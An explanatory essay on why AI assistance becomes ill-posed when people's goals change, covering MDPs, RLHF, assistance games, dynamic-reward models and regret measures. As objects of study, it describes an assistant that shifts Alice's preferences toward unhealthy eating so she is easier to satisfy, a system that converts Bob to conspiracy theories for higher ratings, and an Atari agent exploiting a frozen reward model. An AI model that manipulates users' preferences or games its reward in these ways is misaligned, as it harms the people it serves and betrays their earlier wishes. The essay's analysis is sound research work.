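# Why assisting people becomes ill-posed when their objectives change over time

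## What does an assistant need to know about a person's goals?

An AI assistant is a computer program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by answering questions, ordering groceries or helping to build a house in a video game. The field of AI alignment tries to make such programs act as people want them to. In most of its methods, developers capture a person's goals in a single mathematical function and train the assistant towards whatever behaviour scores highest on it. But people change, over years or over an afternoon, and sometimes because of the assistant. They may then disagree with their earlier judgement about which help was best.

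*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, a user with health problems. She asks her assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her some fast food. Even if the assistant knows exactly what Alice wanted at both times, it still has to choose which request to follow.

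Some people will say that she is an adult and should get her burger. Others will say that she foresaw this moment and asked for help with it. The theory of assistance, in its usual form, can't settle this disagreement because it has no way to represent it.

### A decision problem in numbers

The standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four ingredients:

- a set of states S, the ways the world may be;
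- a set of actions A that the assistant can take;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number to each step, standing for how much the person values it.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The assistant's policy specifies what it does in every situation it may meet. The horizon H is the number of steps ahead over which it adds up reward. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …, with H terms.

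Suppose an assistant arranges a person's dinners for three evenings, starting with an empty kitchen. A takeaway dinner is worth 3 to this person. If the assistant orders groceries instead, the person eats toast that evening, which is worth 0. With probability 0.8, the delivery arrives and fills the kitchen for the remaining evenings, when each home-cooked dinner is worth 5. If the delivery fails, the kitchen stays empty.

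Takeaway every night adds up to 9. Ordering groceries first gives 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 if the delivery arrives. If it fails, the assistant's best option for the two remaining evenings is takeaway, for a total of 6. The expected total is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, so the best policy is to order groceries, cook if they come and order takeaway if they don't. The best policy also depends on the horizon. With only two evenings to plan for, takeaway gives 6 and ordering groceries first gives an expected 4.6, so takeaway is better.

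An assistant can learn much of this by watching the world. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the environment, which an assistant can learn from enough data, from the goal, which it can't learn from data without a further assumption about how goals show up in behaviour. The assistant can get the 0.8 from a log of past deliveries, but the 3 and the 5 are the person's valuations, and the best plan depends on them. If takeaway were worth 3.1 instead of 3, takeaway every night (9.3) would narrowly beat groceries (9.24). In this model, then, the reward function is what the assistant needs to know about a person's goals, and the practical problem is how to learn it.

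### Learning the reward from feedback

Atari games come with a score, but tasks such as answering someone's email or running a business do not, and people struggle to write one down because they understand their own aims only implicitly. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning this score, or reward function, from user feedback, separately from learning how to achieve what the user wants. A user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, for example by picking the better of two attempts, and a reward model, typically a neural network, learns to predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, then trains a policy to score well on the reward model.

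Reward modelling assumes that people can often judge a result they could not have produced. Because the reward model is separate from the agent, the user doesn't have to rate every one of the agent's trials. Developers can also use the same reward model to train a more capable agent later, provided the reward model is still accurate by then.

Developers do this for chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators judge a language model's responses by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, a reward model learns from their judgements, and further training steers the language model towards responses with high predicted approval. Approval is only a rough measure of benefit, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that it tends to leave out a response's later effects. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write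 in *AssistanceZero* that annotators can mistake an unhelpful response for a helpful one, and that scoring responses one at a time gives a chatbot little reason to ask what the user meant.

### Assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues work on a rival approach, the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this approach its standard form. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. In the simplest use of that idea, the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own, so a robot that watches people in the morning will try to get coffee for itself. The robot must instead aim to maximise the human's reward, and it has to learn what that reward is.

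The game has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ determines the reward function. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the initial probability of each possible value. At every step, both act and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ is the robot's. Because the reward depends on θ, the robot benefits from learning about θ from the human, and the human benefits from acting in ways that make θ easier to infer.

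Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each in the middle third, and two paperclips above it, and the robot starts out treating every θ as equally likely. If the robot sees the human make two staples, it can infer that θ is below 1/3, with an average of 1/6, and it does best by acting as if θ were 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

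At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But a robot that expects people to work as if alone would respond with ninety staples, worth 45.9, when fifty of each would have been worth 50. A human who thinks ahead will therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. The human teaches the robot because doing so raises their shared score, so no one has to add teaching as a separate goal.

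For years such games had fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up with AssistanceZero, a program that helps a player build a house in Minecraft without access to the plan. Here θ is the plan, a target block for every position in the grid, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1, and each wrong one −1. The program combines a neural network that predicts the player's actions and rewards with a search through possible moves. With a simulated player, it raised the share of the house completed from about 71 to about 80 per cent and cut the player's own building actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

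In one scene, the assistant has built the walls too tall. The player breaks one block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other excess blocks. The inference is impressive, but the assistant can only interpret the broken block as a sign that the player wanted lower walls all along. Its 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals don't account for a player who liked tall walls until they were built.

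### The parameter that never moves

The 2016 paper's definition fixes the person's goal. It describes θ as "static reward parameters", which are drawn at random along with the first state, and only the world changes after that. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise draw the house plan once per episode, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also draw the goal once in their 2026 paper. They identify a class of games in which a single time step can reveal the human's goal with certainty, which is very useful as long as the goal doesn't change in later steps.

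Reward modelling has no explicit clause of this kind, and Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback throughout training. But they recommend it because agents learn to exploit the errors of a frozen reward model. In an Atari experiment they reproduce, the agent's score according to the frozen model kept rising while its real game score fell sharply. Fresh feedback in this case corrects the estimate of a fixed target, the game score. When they set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should serve, they mention conflicts between different users' preferences, but not between one user's preferences at different times.

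A person with a fixed reward function can still make different requests in different circumstances. The person in the dinner example wants takeaway when the kitchen is empty and a home-cooked meal when it is full, under the same reward function. Because that function is fixed, all evidence about θ bears on the same quantity and accumulates. In the 2016 game, the robot can act optimally using only the current state of the world and its current belief about θ. The two-player problem then reduces to a one-player problem with one hidden state for each pair of a world state and a value of θ. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of two partners who each hold private information. A single reward function also puts every policy on one scale, so the best policy is well defined.

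Researchers know that treating a person's goals as fixed is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell describes the game as a model of helping a fully informed person with a static utility function, and lists changing preferences as a topic for future study, to learn when value alignment is "well-defined and feasible". Carroll and colleagues show that the assumption must eventually fail by pointing out that hardly anyone would expect the best available technique for learning reward functions to give the same output if it were run on the same person twice, eighty years apart.

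Recent theory partly relaxes the assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preference differ from one round to the next, and they give the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for such repeated games. But their model fixes the whole sequence of preferences before the first round, so the assistant cannot alter it, and each round is judged only by that round's preference. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that learning has fundamental limits if an adversary may choose each new preference based on earlier rounds. A real person is not an adversary, so the result does not rule out learning to help someone whose tastes respond to the assistant, but it suggests that fixing preferences in advance is more than a mathematical convenience.

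### What "ill-posed" means

In 1902, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three criteria for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it is stable, meaning that a small change in the data causes only a small change in the solution. A problem that fails any of these criteria is ill-posed.

For an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon, a best plan always exists. It is less stable than one might expect. In the dinner example, a change from 3 to 3.1 switched the best plan from groceries to takeaway. Yet an assistant that missed the change would lose only 0.06 out of 9.3, so the switch hardly matters. Ties are harmless for a similar reason, since the assistant can choose at random between two plans that score the same.

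Uniqueness fails in a more serious way when θ can change. In the office supplies example, θ might be 1/6 when the human gives the hint and 5/6 by the time the goods arrive. Under the earlier value, ninety staples are worth 75 and ninety paperclips are worth 15. Under the later value, these figures are reversed. Fifty of each are worth 50 under both values, but are not the best choice under either. Each value of θ gives a definite answer, but the instruction to maximise the person's reward does not specify which value to use. Assistance becomes ill-posed because the problem as stated does not determine an answer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that current alignment practice "leaves underdetermined" which preferences an assistant should optimise.

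Changing objectives pose a different problem from the uncertainty that assistance games handle well. A robot that is unsure whether a person's θ is 1/6 or 5/6 can find out by watching them. But once it knows that θ has changed from one value to the other, there is nothing more to learn that would tell it which value to serve, unless the person has some deeper preference that ranks the two. The difficulty remains even when Carroll and colleagues assume an assistant that fully knows a person's reward functions and how they change.

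In the second half of the story about Alice, developers trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her health concerns raised her satisfaction more than steadily encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her first request and supports a routine of unhealthy eating, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who made that request might be horrified by the outcome, because the assistant itself moved her θ to a value at which she is easier to satisfy.

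## Why does a change of goals leave no single best way to help?

Alice's assistant changed what she wanted. An ordinary MDP can't describe this, because its reward function stays the same whatever the assistant does. Carroll and colleagues therefore extend it to a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which the person can change as well as the world. A DR-MDP keeps the states S and actions A of an ordinary MDP. Its other ingredients are:

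- a set of cognitive states Θ, the ways the person may be;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′ when the world is in s and the person is in θ;
- a reward function Rθ(s, a, s′) for every θ in Θ.

A person's cognitive state is everything about them at a given time that affects how they judge the assistant's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. A "self" is shorthand for a person in one cognitive state, and doesn't imply that they are literally several people.

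θ has two uses in this model. In the transition function, it is the person's current cognitive state, which can change from step to step. In Rθ, it is the point of view from which the person can judge any step, including steps that happen while they are in a different cognitive state. For example, someone who has just given up smoking can judge today whether a friend should refuse them a cigarette when they crave one tomorrow, and they will also have a view on this during the craving.

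Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if developers ran it on the person in that state. Because such methods pick up moods and mistaken beliefs along with preferences, a change in any of these can show up as a change of reward function. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count being full after breakfast as such a change, but that decision is up to whoever applies their model.

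### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has only one world state, so the only thing that changes is a user called Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. Otherwise, he is his natural self, whatever he was before.

Natural Bob gives +10 to each step where the system does nothing and −100 to each step where it shows him conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and +100 to showing conspiracy theories. Each applies his ratings to every step, including those where the other self is present. For example, natural Bob doesn't want to be shown conspiracy theories even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist.

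A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total of Rθ over the whole horizon. The same reward function, Rθ, is used to evaluate every step, even if the person's objectives change along the way. The totals over ten steps are as follows.

| Steps with conspiracy theories | Total according to natural Bob | Total according to influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | −1000 |
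| 5 | −450 | 0 |
| 10 | −1000 | +1000 |

If the system shows conspiracy theories at k of the ten steps, natural Bob's total is 100 − 110k and influenced Bob's is 200k − 1000. The timing of those steps doesn't affect either total. Each additional one lowers natural Bob's total and raises influenced Bob's, so no policy is best for both, and any change to a policy that improves one total worsens the other.

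Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal under every θ the person could reach. An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with a single θ, so it can't be ambiguous in this way.

The problem in this example is ambiguous because the two selves rank the two actions in opposite orders. The size of the numbers doesn't matter, since each self ranks the policies on his own scale and the definition never compares the two scales. If influenced Bob's ratings were a thousand times larger or smaller, the problem would still be ambiguous.

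A sceptic should therefore ask whether people really hold such views about times when they will have changed. Carroll and colleagues defend natural Bob's ratings as plausible for a person to report. Someone who thinks badly of conspiracy theorists may want conspiracy material kept from him most of all if he becomes one. Influenced Bob's ratings are harder to believe at first, but converts to a cause often think that the unconverted most need to hear about it.

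Normative ambiguity rules out a policy that every self considers best, but the selves can still agree that some policies are bad. For example, if the system could also insult Bob, and both selves rated an insult at −200, they would agree that it should never insult him.

A change of reward function doesn't always produce ambiguity, either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the person initially rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Their ratings have changed a great deal, but both selves think the assistant should do nothing, so that policy is best for both.

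### Choosing how to score a life

One possible way to settle Bob's case is to add up the ratings he gives as he goes along. This sum is an example of an assistance objective, a rule U(ξ) that scores a whole course of events ξ. Here ξ records the state of the world, the person's cognitive state and the assistant's action at every step. A policy is optimal under U if it has the highest expected score. Because ξ includes the cognitive states, U can use a different one to evaluate each step.

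The best policy depends on which of Bob's preferences we use to score it. If we judge each step by his preferences at that step, showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, and doing nothing scores 100. If we judge every step by his initial preferences, doing nothing still scores 100, but showing him conspiracy theories scores −1000.

Once someone has picked a rule U, the ambiguity disappears. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any U, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies as the DR-MDP. They construct it by including the whole history in the state and setting the reward to zero until the last step, when it equals U(ξ). Standard methods can in principle solve this MDP, so the difficulty with changing goals lies in choosing U, which has to come from outside the mathematics.

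Carroll and colleagues think it does not come from the structure of the problem, and they support this with a second example that uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana rates inaction at +10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates inaction at −100 and a nudge at +100, and she wants to be nudged even at future times when she will be tired and won't want it.

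Diana's case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Yet many people would side with the Bob who has not yet seen the conspiracy theories, and with the Diana who has already been to the gym. No rule based only on the formal structure can agree with them in both cases. Someone who thinks tired Diana has every right to stay on the couch won't have this problem here, but may well have it with another story that has the same rewards and transitions.

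An obvious objection is that the model leaves out too much, and that a fuller description would distinguish Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this, but answer that reward-learning methods could easily produce the same rewards for both people in practice. A designer can write a special rule for each of two toy examples, but a social media system will face thousands of such choices, about hobbies, travel and political parties, and needs one rule for all of them. This seems a good argument against inferring the right answer from the learned rewards, though it leaves open whether there is a right answer.

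In an earlier abstract of the paper, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the current approach to alignment leaves these questions undetermined, "making it ill-posed". In the milder published abstract, they write instead that assuming static preferences "may undermine the soundness of existing alignment techniques".

A problem is ill-posed if its statement doesn't fix an answer. This is different from saying that a technique is unsound, which means that developers who use it may get systems that behave badly. Whether they do depends on which judge the technique uses in practice. The definitions and Bob's example support the charge of ill-posedness, but only for tasks in which the selves a person could become disagree about the best policy. Bob's example proves that such tasks can exist, but it can't show that the whole approach is ill-posed, because a task on which all the selves agree does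 have an answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) qualifies the claim correctly, calling alignment "underdetermined without assumptions about which evolving preferences should count".

The number of real tasks with this problem depends on how changes in a person are connected to the assistant's decisions, and in particular on whether the assistant causes those changes.

### What counts as influence

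People change even without an assistant, so an assistant's influence has to be defined against a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the assistant does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that results from the inaction policy. A policy influences the person's reward function if it leads to a different distribution from this one.

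Suppose someone has a 50 per cent chance of losing interest in chess this year if the assistant does nothing. An assistant that raises the chance to 60 per cent influences them, and so does one that lowers it to 40. Keeping people as they are can therefore count as influence if they would otherwise have changed. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the change is good. A language tutor who leaves a student with a love of Italian films has influenced the student's reward function, even if the student welcomes the change.

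An assistance objective creates an influence incentive when all of its optimal policies influence the person. Maximizing influenced Bob's total creates this incentive because the only optimal policy is to show conspiracy theories at every step. Maximizing natural Bob's total does not, because the only optimal policy is inaction. There is also no incentive when two policies tie for best and one of them leaves the person's development alone.

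Carroll and colleagues deliberately define "incentive" broadly, so that it includes cases where changing the person isn't a means to a higher score. They imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to alter what people want, this objective creates an influence incentive, even though what people want doesn't affect the score. Narrower definitions in earlier work would treat the change as a side effect. The broad definition seems more useful for the person being influenced, although for many products it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would be.

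### When each decision matters only at its own moment

Most changes in what people want have nothing to do with an AI assistant. Kanwal and Tran collect research on many causes, including age, hunger, scarcity, and past choices, since people can come to value something more after choosing it. Some of these changes cause no trouble for an assistant.

Suppose an assistant orders someone's lunch for ten days. On five of the days the person is ravenous and rates curry at 1 and salad at 0. On the other five they are not very hungry and rate salad at 1 and curry at 0. Lunch on one day has no effect on the next. The assistant should order curry on the ravenous days and salad on the others, for a total of 10 out of 10.

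Even this case could be normatively ambiguous if the definition is read literally. If the ravenous self applied its ratings to all ten lunches, it would want curry every day and would give the sensible policy only 5. But it would be odd to choose someone's lunch on Thursday, when they are no longer hungry, based on how hungry they were on Monday. The problem is well-posed because each lunch concerns only that day's self. This is an assumption about whose judgement counts, but hardly anyone would dispute it. Normative ambiguity is therefore better read as a warning than as proof of a real conflict, and one also has to ask whether the selves who disagree have any stake in the matter.

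The repeated assistance games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the same structure as the lunches. Preferences are fixed before play begins. In each round, the human takes an action, and the assistant responds after seeing the action but not the preference behind it. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

Since nobody could know the sequence of preferences in advance, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success against the fixed pair of policies that would have done best in hindsight. One policy turns the human's preferences into actions, and the other turns those actions into the assistant's responses, so together they work like a code. Regret is the shortfall from this benchmark.

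The algorithms guarantee the human and the assistant a total of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the benchmark, minus a regret of order T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this regret is about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and the regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The human and the assistant can reduce the regret to order √T, or about 100 over 10,000 rounds, if they agree beforehand on a code in which a sequence of human actions specifies the assistant's next policy.

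The 63 per cent figure comes from the difficulty of finding a good code. Suppose a person has ten possible preferences but only three signals. The assistant can then have at most three different responses, and the best code uses the three that together suit the most preferences. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is to pick a few sets that together contain as many items as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, with regret that stays small, unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which few computer scientists expect.

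The guarantees hold only if the human also follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which people ordering lunch will not do. All these obstacles limit how close the pair can get to a target, but the target itself is well defined, even though the person's preferences keep changing.

### When a later self lives with the result

An assistant can track someone's changing tastes by updating its estimate of what they want and acting on the latest estimate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises this kind of personalisation for targeting the preferences it currently infers, and so failing to account for changes in the user. This does no harm when the assistant is choosing lunch, but it is a bigger problem when a decision made today still applies after the person has changed.

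Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to sign a three-year lease for her on either a city flat or a village house. She now values each year in the flat at 5 and each year in the house at 1. After the first year she will have a child, and from then on her ratings will be reversed. The assistant's choice affects neither her current ratings, nor whether she has the child, nor how her ratings change.

If Nadia as she is now judges all three years, the flat gets 15 and the house 3, but if the later Nadia judges them, the scores are reversed. Neither lease is best according to both. The problem is therefore normatively ambiguous, even though the assistant doesn't influence her reward function, which changes in the same way whichever lease it signs. The assistant also can't give each self what she wants, as it could with the lunches, because one lease covers all three years.

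If each year's Nadia judges her own year, the flat scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 and the house scores 1 + 5 + 5 = 11. That is a reasonable way to decide, but present Nadia might not accept it. She may see the move to the village as a loss of nerve she wants to prevent.

If she knows about the coming change and is happy to defer to her later tastes, however, she will already rate the last two years as her later self does. Her totals are then 7 for the flat and 11 for the house, and both selves choose the house. So a foreseeable change leads to conflict only if the earlier self refuses to defer to the later one. People probably defer quite readily about furniture, but much less readily about their faith, politics or sobriety.

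Alice did not defer to her later wishes when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant need not have caused her later order for fast food. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people often plan to wait for a better outcome while both options are far off, then prefer the immediate one as the choice approaches, without having learned anything new. An assistant that had never influenced Alice could still receive both of her instructions, and would have to disobey one of them.

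### When the assistant causes the change

In the lease example, the assistant can at least list the goals it has to serve, which are Nadia's goals for the first year and her different goals for the two years after that. The system helping Bob can't make such a list before choosing a policy, because the policy determines which goals he will have.

The guarantees for repeated assistance games fail against an adversary who reacts to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this with a simple game in which there are N possible preferences, the human has N − 1 signals, and the assistant earns 1 for naming the current preference correctly and 0 otherwise.

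For each signal, the assistant can name at most one preference with probability above one half, however the two players randomise. The N − 1 signals can therefore cover at most N − 1 of the N preferences. The adversary picks one that they don't cover, and the assistant gets it right at most half the time. In hindsight, some preference must have come up in at most T/N of the T rounds. A fixed code with one signal for each of the other preferences would have been right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. The expected regret is at least the difference, (N − 2)/(2N) × T. With three preferences, that is a sixth of all rounds, however long the game lasts.

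It is easy to read too much into the result, which describes a worst case and a failure of communication. Each round is still evaluated only by the preference held in that round, so the person's selves at different times never disagree.

The benchmark is also odd because it measures how well another code would have done against the preferences that actually came up. If preferences respond to play, a pair using that code would have met different preferences. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) had already raised this objection to the standard notion of regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They argue that regret "loses much of its meaning" once the environment reacts to the learner's actions.

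The proof uses an adversary that sets losses based only on the learner's first action. If that action is a certain y, the learner loses 1 in every later round regardless of what it does then. After any other first action, it never loses. A learner that starts with y could have avoided all of these losses by starting differently, yet its standard regret is zero because no other action would have done better in any later round. An assistant could likewise have zero standard regret after making a user permanently impossible to please on the first day.

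Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret instead. It compares the learner's result with what would have happened if the learner had followed the alternative from the start, including how the adversary would have reacted. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same measure for opponents who adapt. Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that if the adversary's memory is unlimited, no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because one bad opening move may worsen its results in every later round.

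If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, learning becomes possible again. The learner repeats each action for a batch of more than m rounds, so that the effects of its earlier choices wear off, and then judges the action by its average result. That might work for an assistant whose user is briefly irritated by a bad joke, but not for one that has converted its user to a new view of the world, because that effect may never wear off.

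Applied to Bob, both measures score each step by the goals he has at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories at all ten steps scores 800. Doing nothing instead, with Bob's transformation held fixed, scores 10 − 9 × 100 = −890, so the policy of showing them has no regret. Doing nothing at all ten steps scores 100. Showing him conspiracy theories instead, with Bob held in his natural state, scores −1000, so the policy of doing nothing has no regret either. Both policies therefore pass the standard test, even though they are opposites.

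Policy regret does separate them, because it compares the 800 directly with the 100. A system that left Bob alone has a policy regret of 700, so by this measure it should have made him a conspiracy theorist. But the 800 combines influenced Bob's nine enthusiastic ratings with natural Bob's single complaint, and a system can collect those nine ratings only by overriding the complaint. Natural Bob would still rate the same ten steps at −1000 in total.

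## Would a fuller model of the person remove the problem?

People used to working with MDPs may want to treat Bob's conversion as another change in the world. The state of an MDP can include anything that matters to the reward, including Bob's cognitive state θ. The separate functions Rθ then merge into a single reward function, R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′), which the assistant maximises.

A fuller model works well for many tasks. In the lunch example, a designer can add hunger to the state, and nobody will object when the assistant stops acting on Monday's appetite.

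### Putting the person into the state

In Bob's case, someone still has to specify the values of R. Four kinds of step are possible, and each version of Bob rates all four.

| Bob before the step | Action | Bob after the step | Rating by Bob before | Rating by Bob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | nothing | natural | +10 | +10 |
| natural | conspiracy theories | influenced | −100 | +100 |
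| influenced | nothing | natural | −100 | +10 |
| influenced | conspiracy theories | influenced | +100 | +100 |

In the two middle rows, Bob changes during the step and would rate it differently before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues consider the most straightforward convention, which is to use his cognitive state at the start of each step. Showing him conspiracy theories ten times then scores 800, as before. But this convention ignores θ′, his state at the end of the step, for no particular reason, and using θ′ instead gives the same ten steps a score of 1000. Someone who thinks that such a conversion disqualifies influenced Bob as a judge can use natural Bob's ratings in all four rows, which gives a score of −1000. All three are valid reward functions on the enlarged state. Adding θ lets the designer record whose ratings should count at each step, but the designer still has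 to decide whose those are.

The merged function also assigns only one number to each step, so it omits the other self's opinion of that step. People can object today to a future in which they are happily manipulated, and Carroll and colleagues keep the separate functions Rθ so that the model includes this objection.

Their theorem that every assistance objective U has an equivalent ordinary MDP can seem to support merging. The theorem holds because the new MDP keeps the history in its state and gives U's score as the reward at the end, so every course of events gets the same score in both problems. Each policy also leads to the same courses of events with the same probabilities, so the best policies are the same.

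Here are the final rewards for a two-step version of Bob's case under two choices of U. The first evaluates each moment by the objectives Bob has at that moment, and the second evaluates everything by the objectives he has at the end.

| Course of events | Judged by the Bob of each moment | Judged by the last Bob |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, nothing | 20 | 20 |
| nothing, conspiracy theories | −90 | 0 |
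| conspiracy theories, nothing | −200 | −90 |
| conspiracy theories, conspiracy theories | 0 | 200 |

Both columns have the same states, actions and transitions, but someone assigned them different rewards. As a result, the best policy is to leave Bob alone in one and to convert him in the other. A static reward function can encode a decision about who should judge, but it can't be used to make that decision.

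The full history isn't always necessary. If Bob judges each moment by the preferences he has at that moment, it is enough to add his current cognitive state to the state of the world. Carroll and colleagues leave open which other objectives don't require the full history. This matters in practice because just ten steps, with two possible actions at each, produce 1,024 possible histories.

### Do tastes really change?

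Another way to get back to a single reward function is to deny that people's tastes change. Carroll and colleagues describe this view as common among economists and quote its most influential statement, a 1977 paper in which George Stigler and Gary Becker wrote that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes". Carroll and colleagues also cite Till Grüne-Yanoff and Sven Ove Hansson, who point out that this can mean either that preferences really are stable or only that explanations that treat them as stable are better, because otherwise one can explain anything by saying that someone's tastes changed.

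The weaker claim is good advice for explaining behaviour, but a designer deciding what to show Bob doesn't mainly need an explanation of his clicks.

The stronger claim is more plausible than it may seem. Suppose someone hears ten operas in a year and enjoys the tenth far more than the first. One can say that they always liked good music and got better at hearing what is going on in an opera. On this account, their enjoyment is a fixed function of the music and their skill, and an assistant that books the first few dull evenings is helping them develop the skill to enjoy later ones.

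This seems a sensible description of opera, but mathematically it is the merged reward function again, with skill in place of θ, and it fits Bob just as easily. One could say that Bob has always enjoyed gripping stories and that the first step gives him the skill to enjoy this kind. That step has a reward of −100 and each of the other nine has a reward of 100, so converting Bob looks worthwhile. The description leaves out natural Bob's objection without answering it.

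People also change their minds because they learn things. Suppose both Bobs want to know the truth and differ only over whether the theories are true. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call this a change of reward function. They suggest that a designer could score every step by how the person would rate it with correct beliefs, so that the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the person. This rule is attractive, but it is still a choice of U. It also requires separating a person's beliefs from their preferences, which current reward-learning methods don't do. And it does little to help with Nadia's three-year lease, because she may know exactly how she will feel about village life after the child arrives and still not want that feeling to decide.

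The person may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film fan who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. In the paper's model, the fan's reward function never changes. The fan experiences the reward of each choice and gradually chooses better, while a predictor tries to infer the reward function from the choices alone.

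How much the predictor can learn depends on how the fan learns. Suppose first that the fan has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average amount they lose by not always making the best choice shrinks to zero. The predictor can then guess that the fan's latest choice is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, these guesses lose at most 1 more in total than the bound on the fan's own losses. But the predictor may never learn anything else about the fan's preferences. A fan who always picks thrillers may dislike everything else or like every genre equally, and their choices would look the same.

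The predictor can do better if the fan chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the fan's current estimate of the option's reward and β measures how reliably the fan picks the better option, because the less popular choices are then informative. If β is 1 and the fan eventually picks thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, then the reward for thrillers is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than for documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that estimates of this kind approach the true reward function, up to a constant, as the fan's own estimates improve.

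An assistant for such a person should usually trust the later choices, since they rest on more experience. But the record of choices could be identical if the fan came to like thrillers because a streaming service kept recommending them. If Bob had settled on conspiracy theories, a predictor using the no-regret method would infer that they had been best for him from the start. Carroll and colleagues had noted a lack of research on how to distinguish a change in someone's rewards from a change in their beliefs about those rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues can't fill this gap, because they assume that the true reward stays fixed.

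The last way to model tastes as stable is to attribute apparent changes in them to the way people weigh the future. Robert Strotz asked in 1955 why people save too little for retirement and then regret it. As Carroll and colleagues recount, he showed that only exponential discounting leads to plans that a person will still want to follow later. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor δ. A person then prefers $110 on one day to $100 the day before if 110δ is more than 100, however far away the two days are.

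People often don't behave like this. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d days away might count for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow then takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. If both payments are moved back thirty days, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100 instead.

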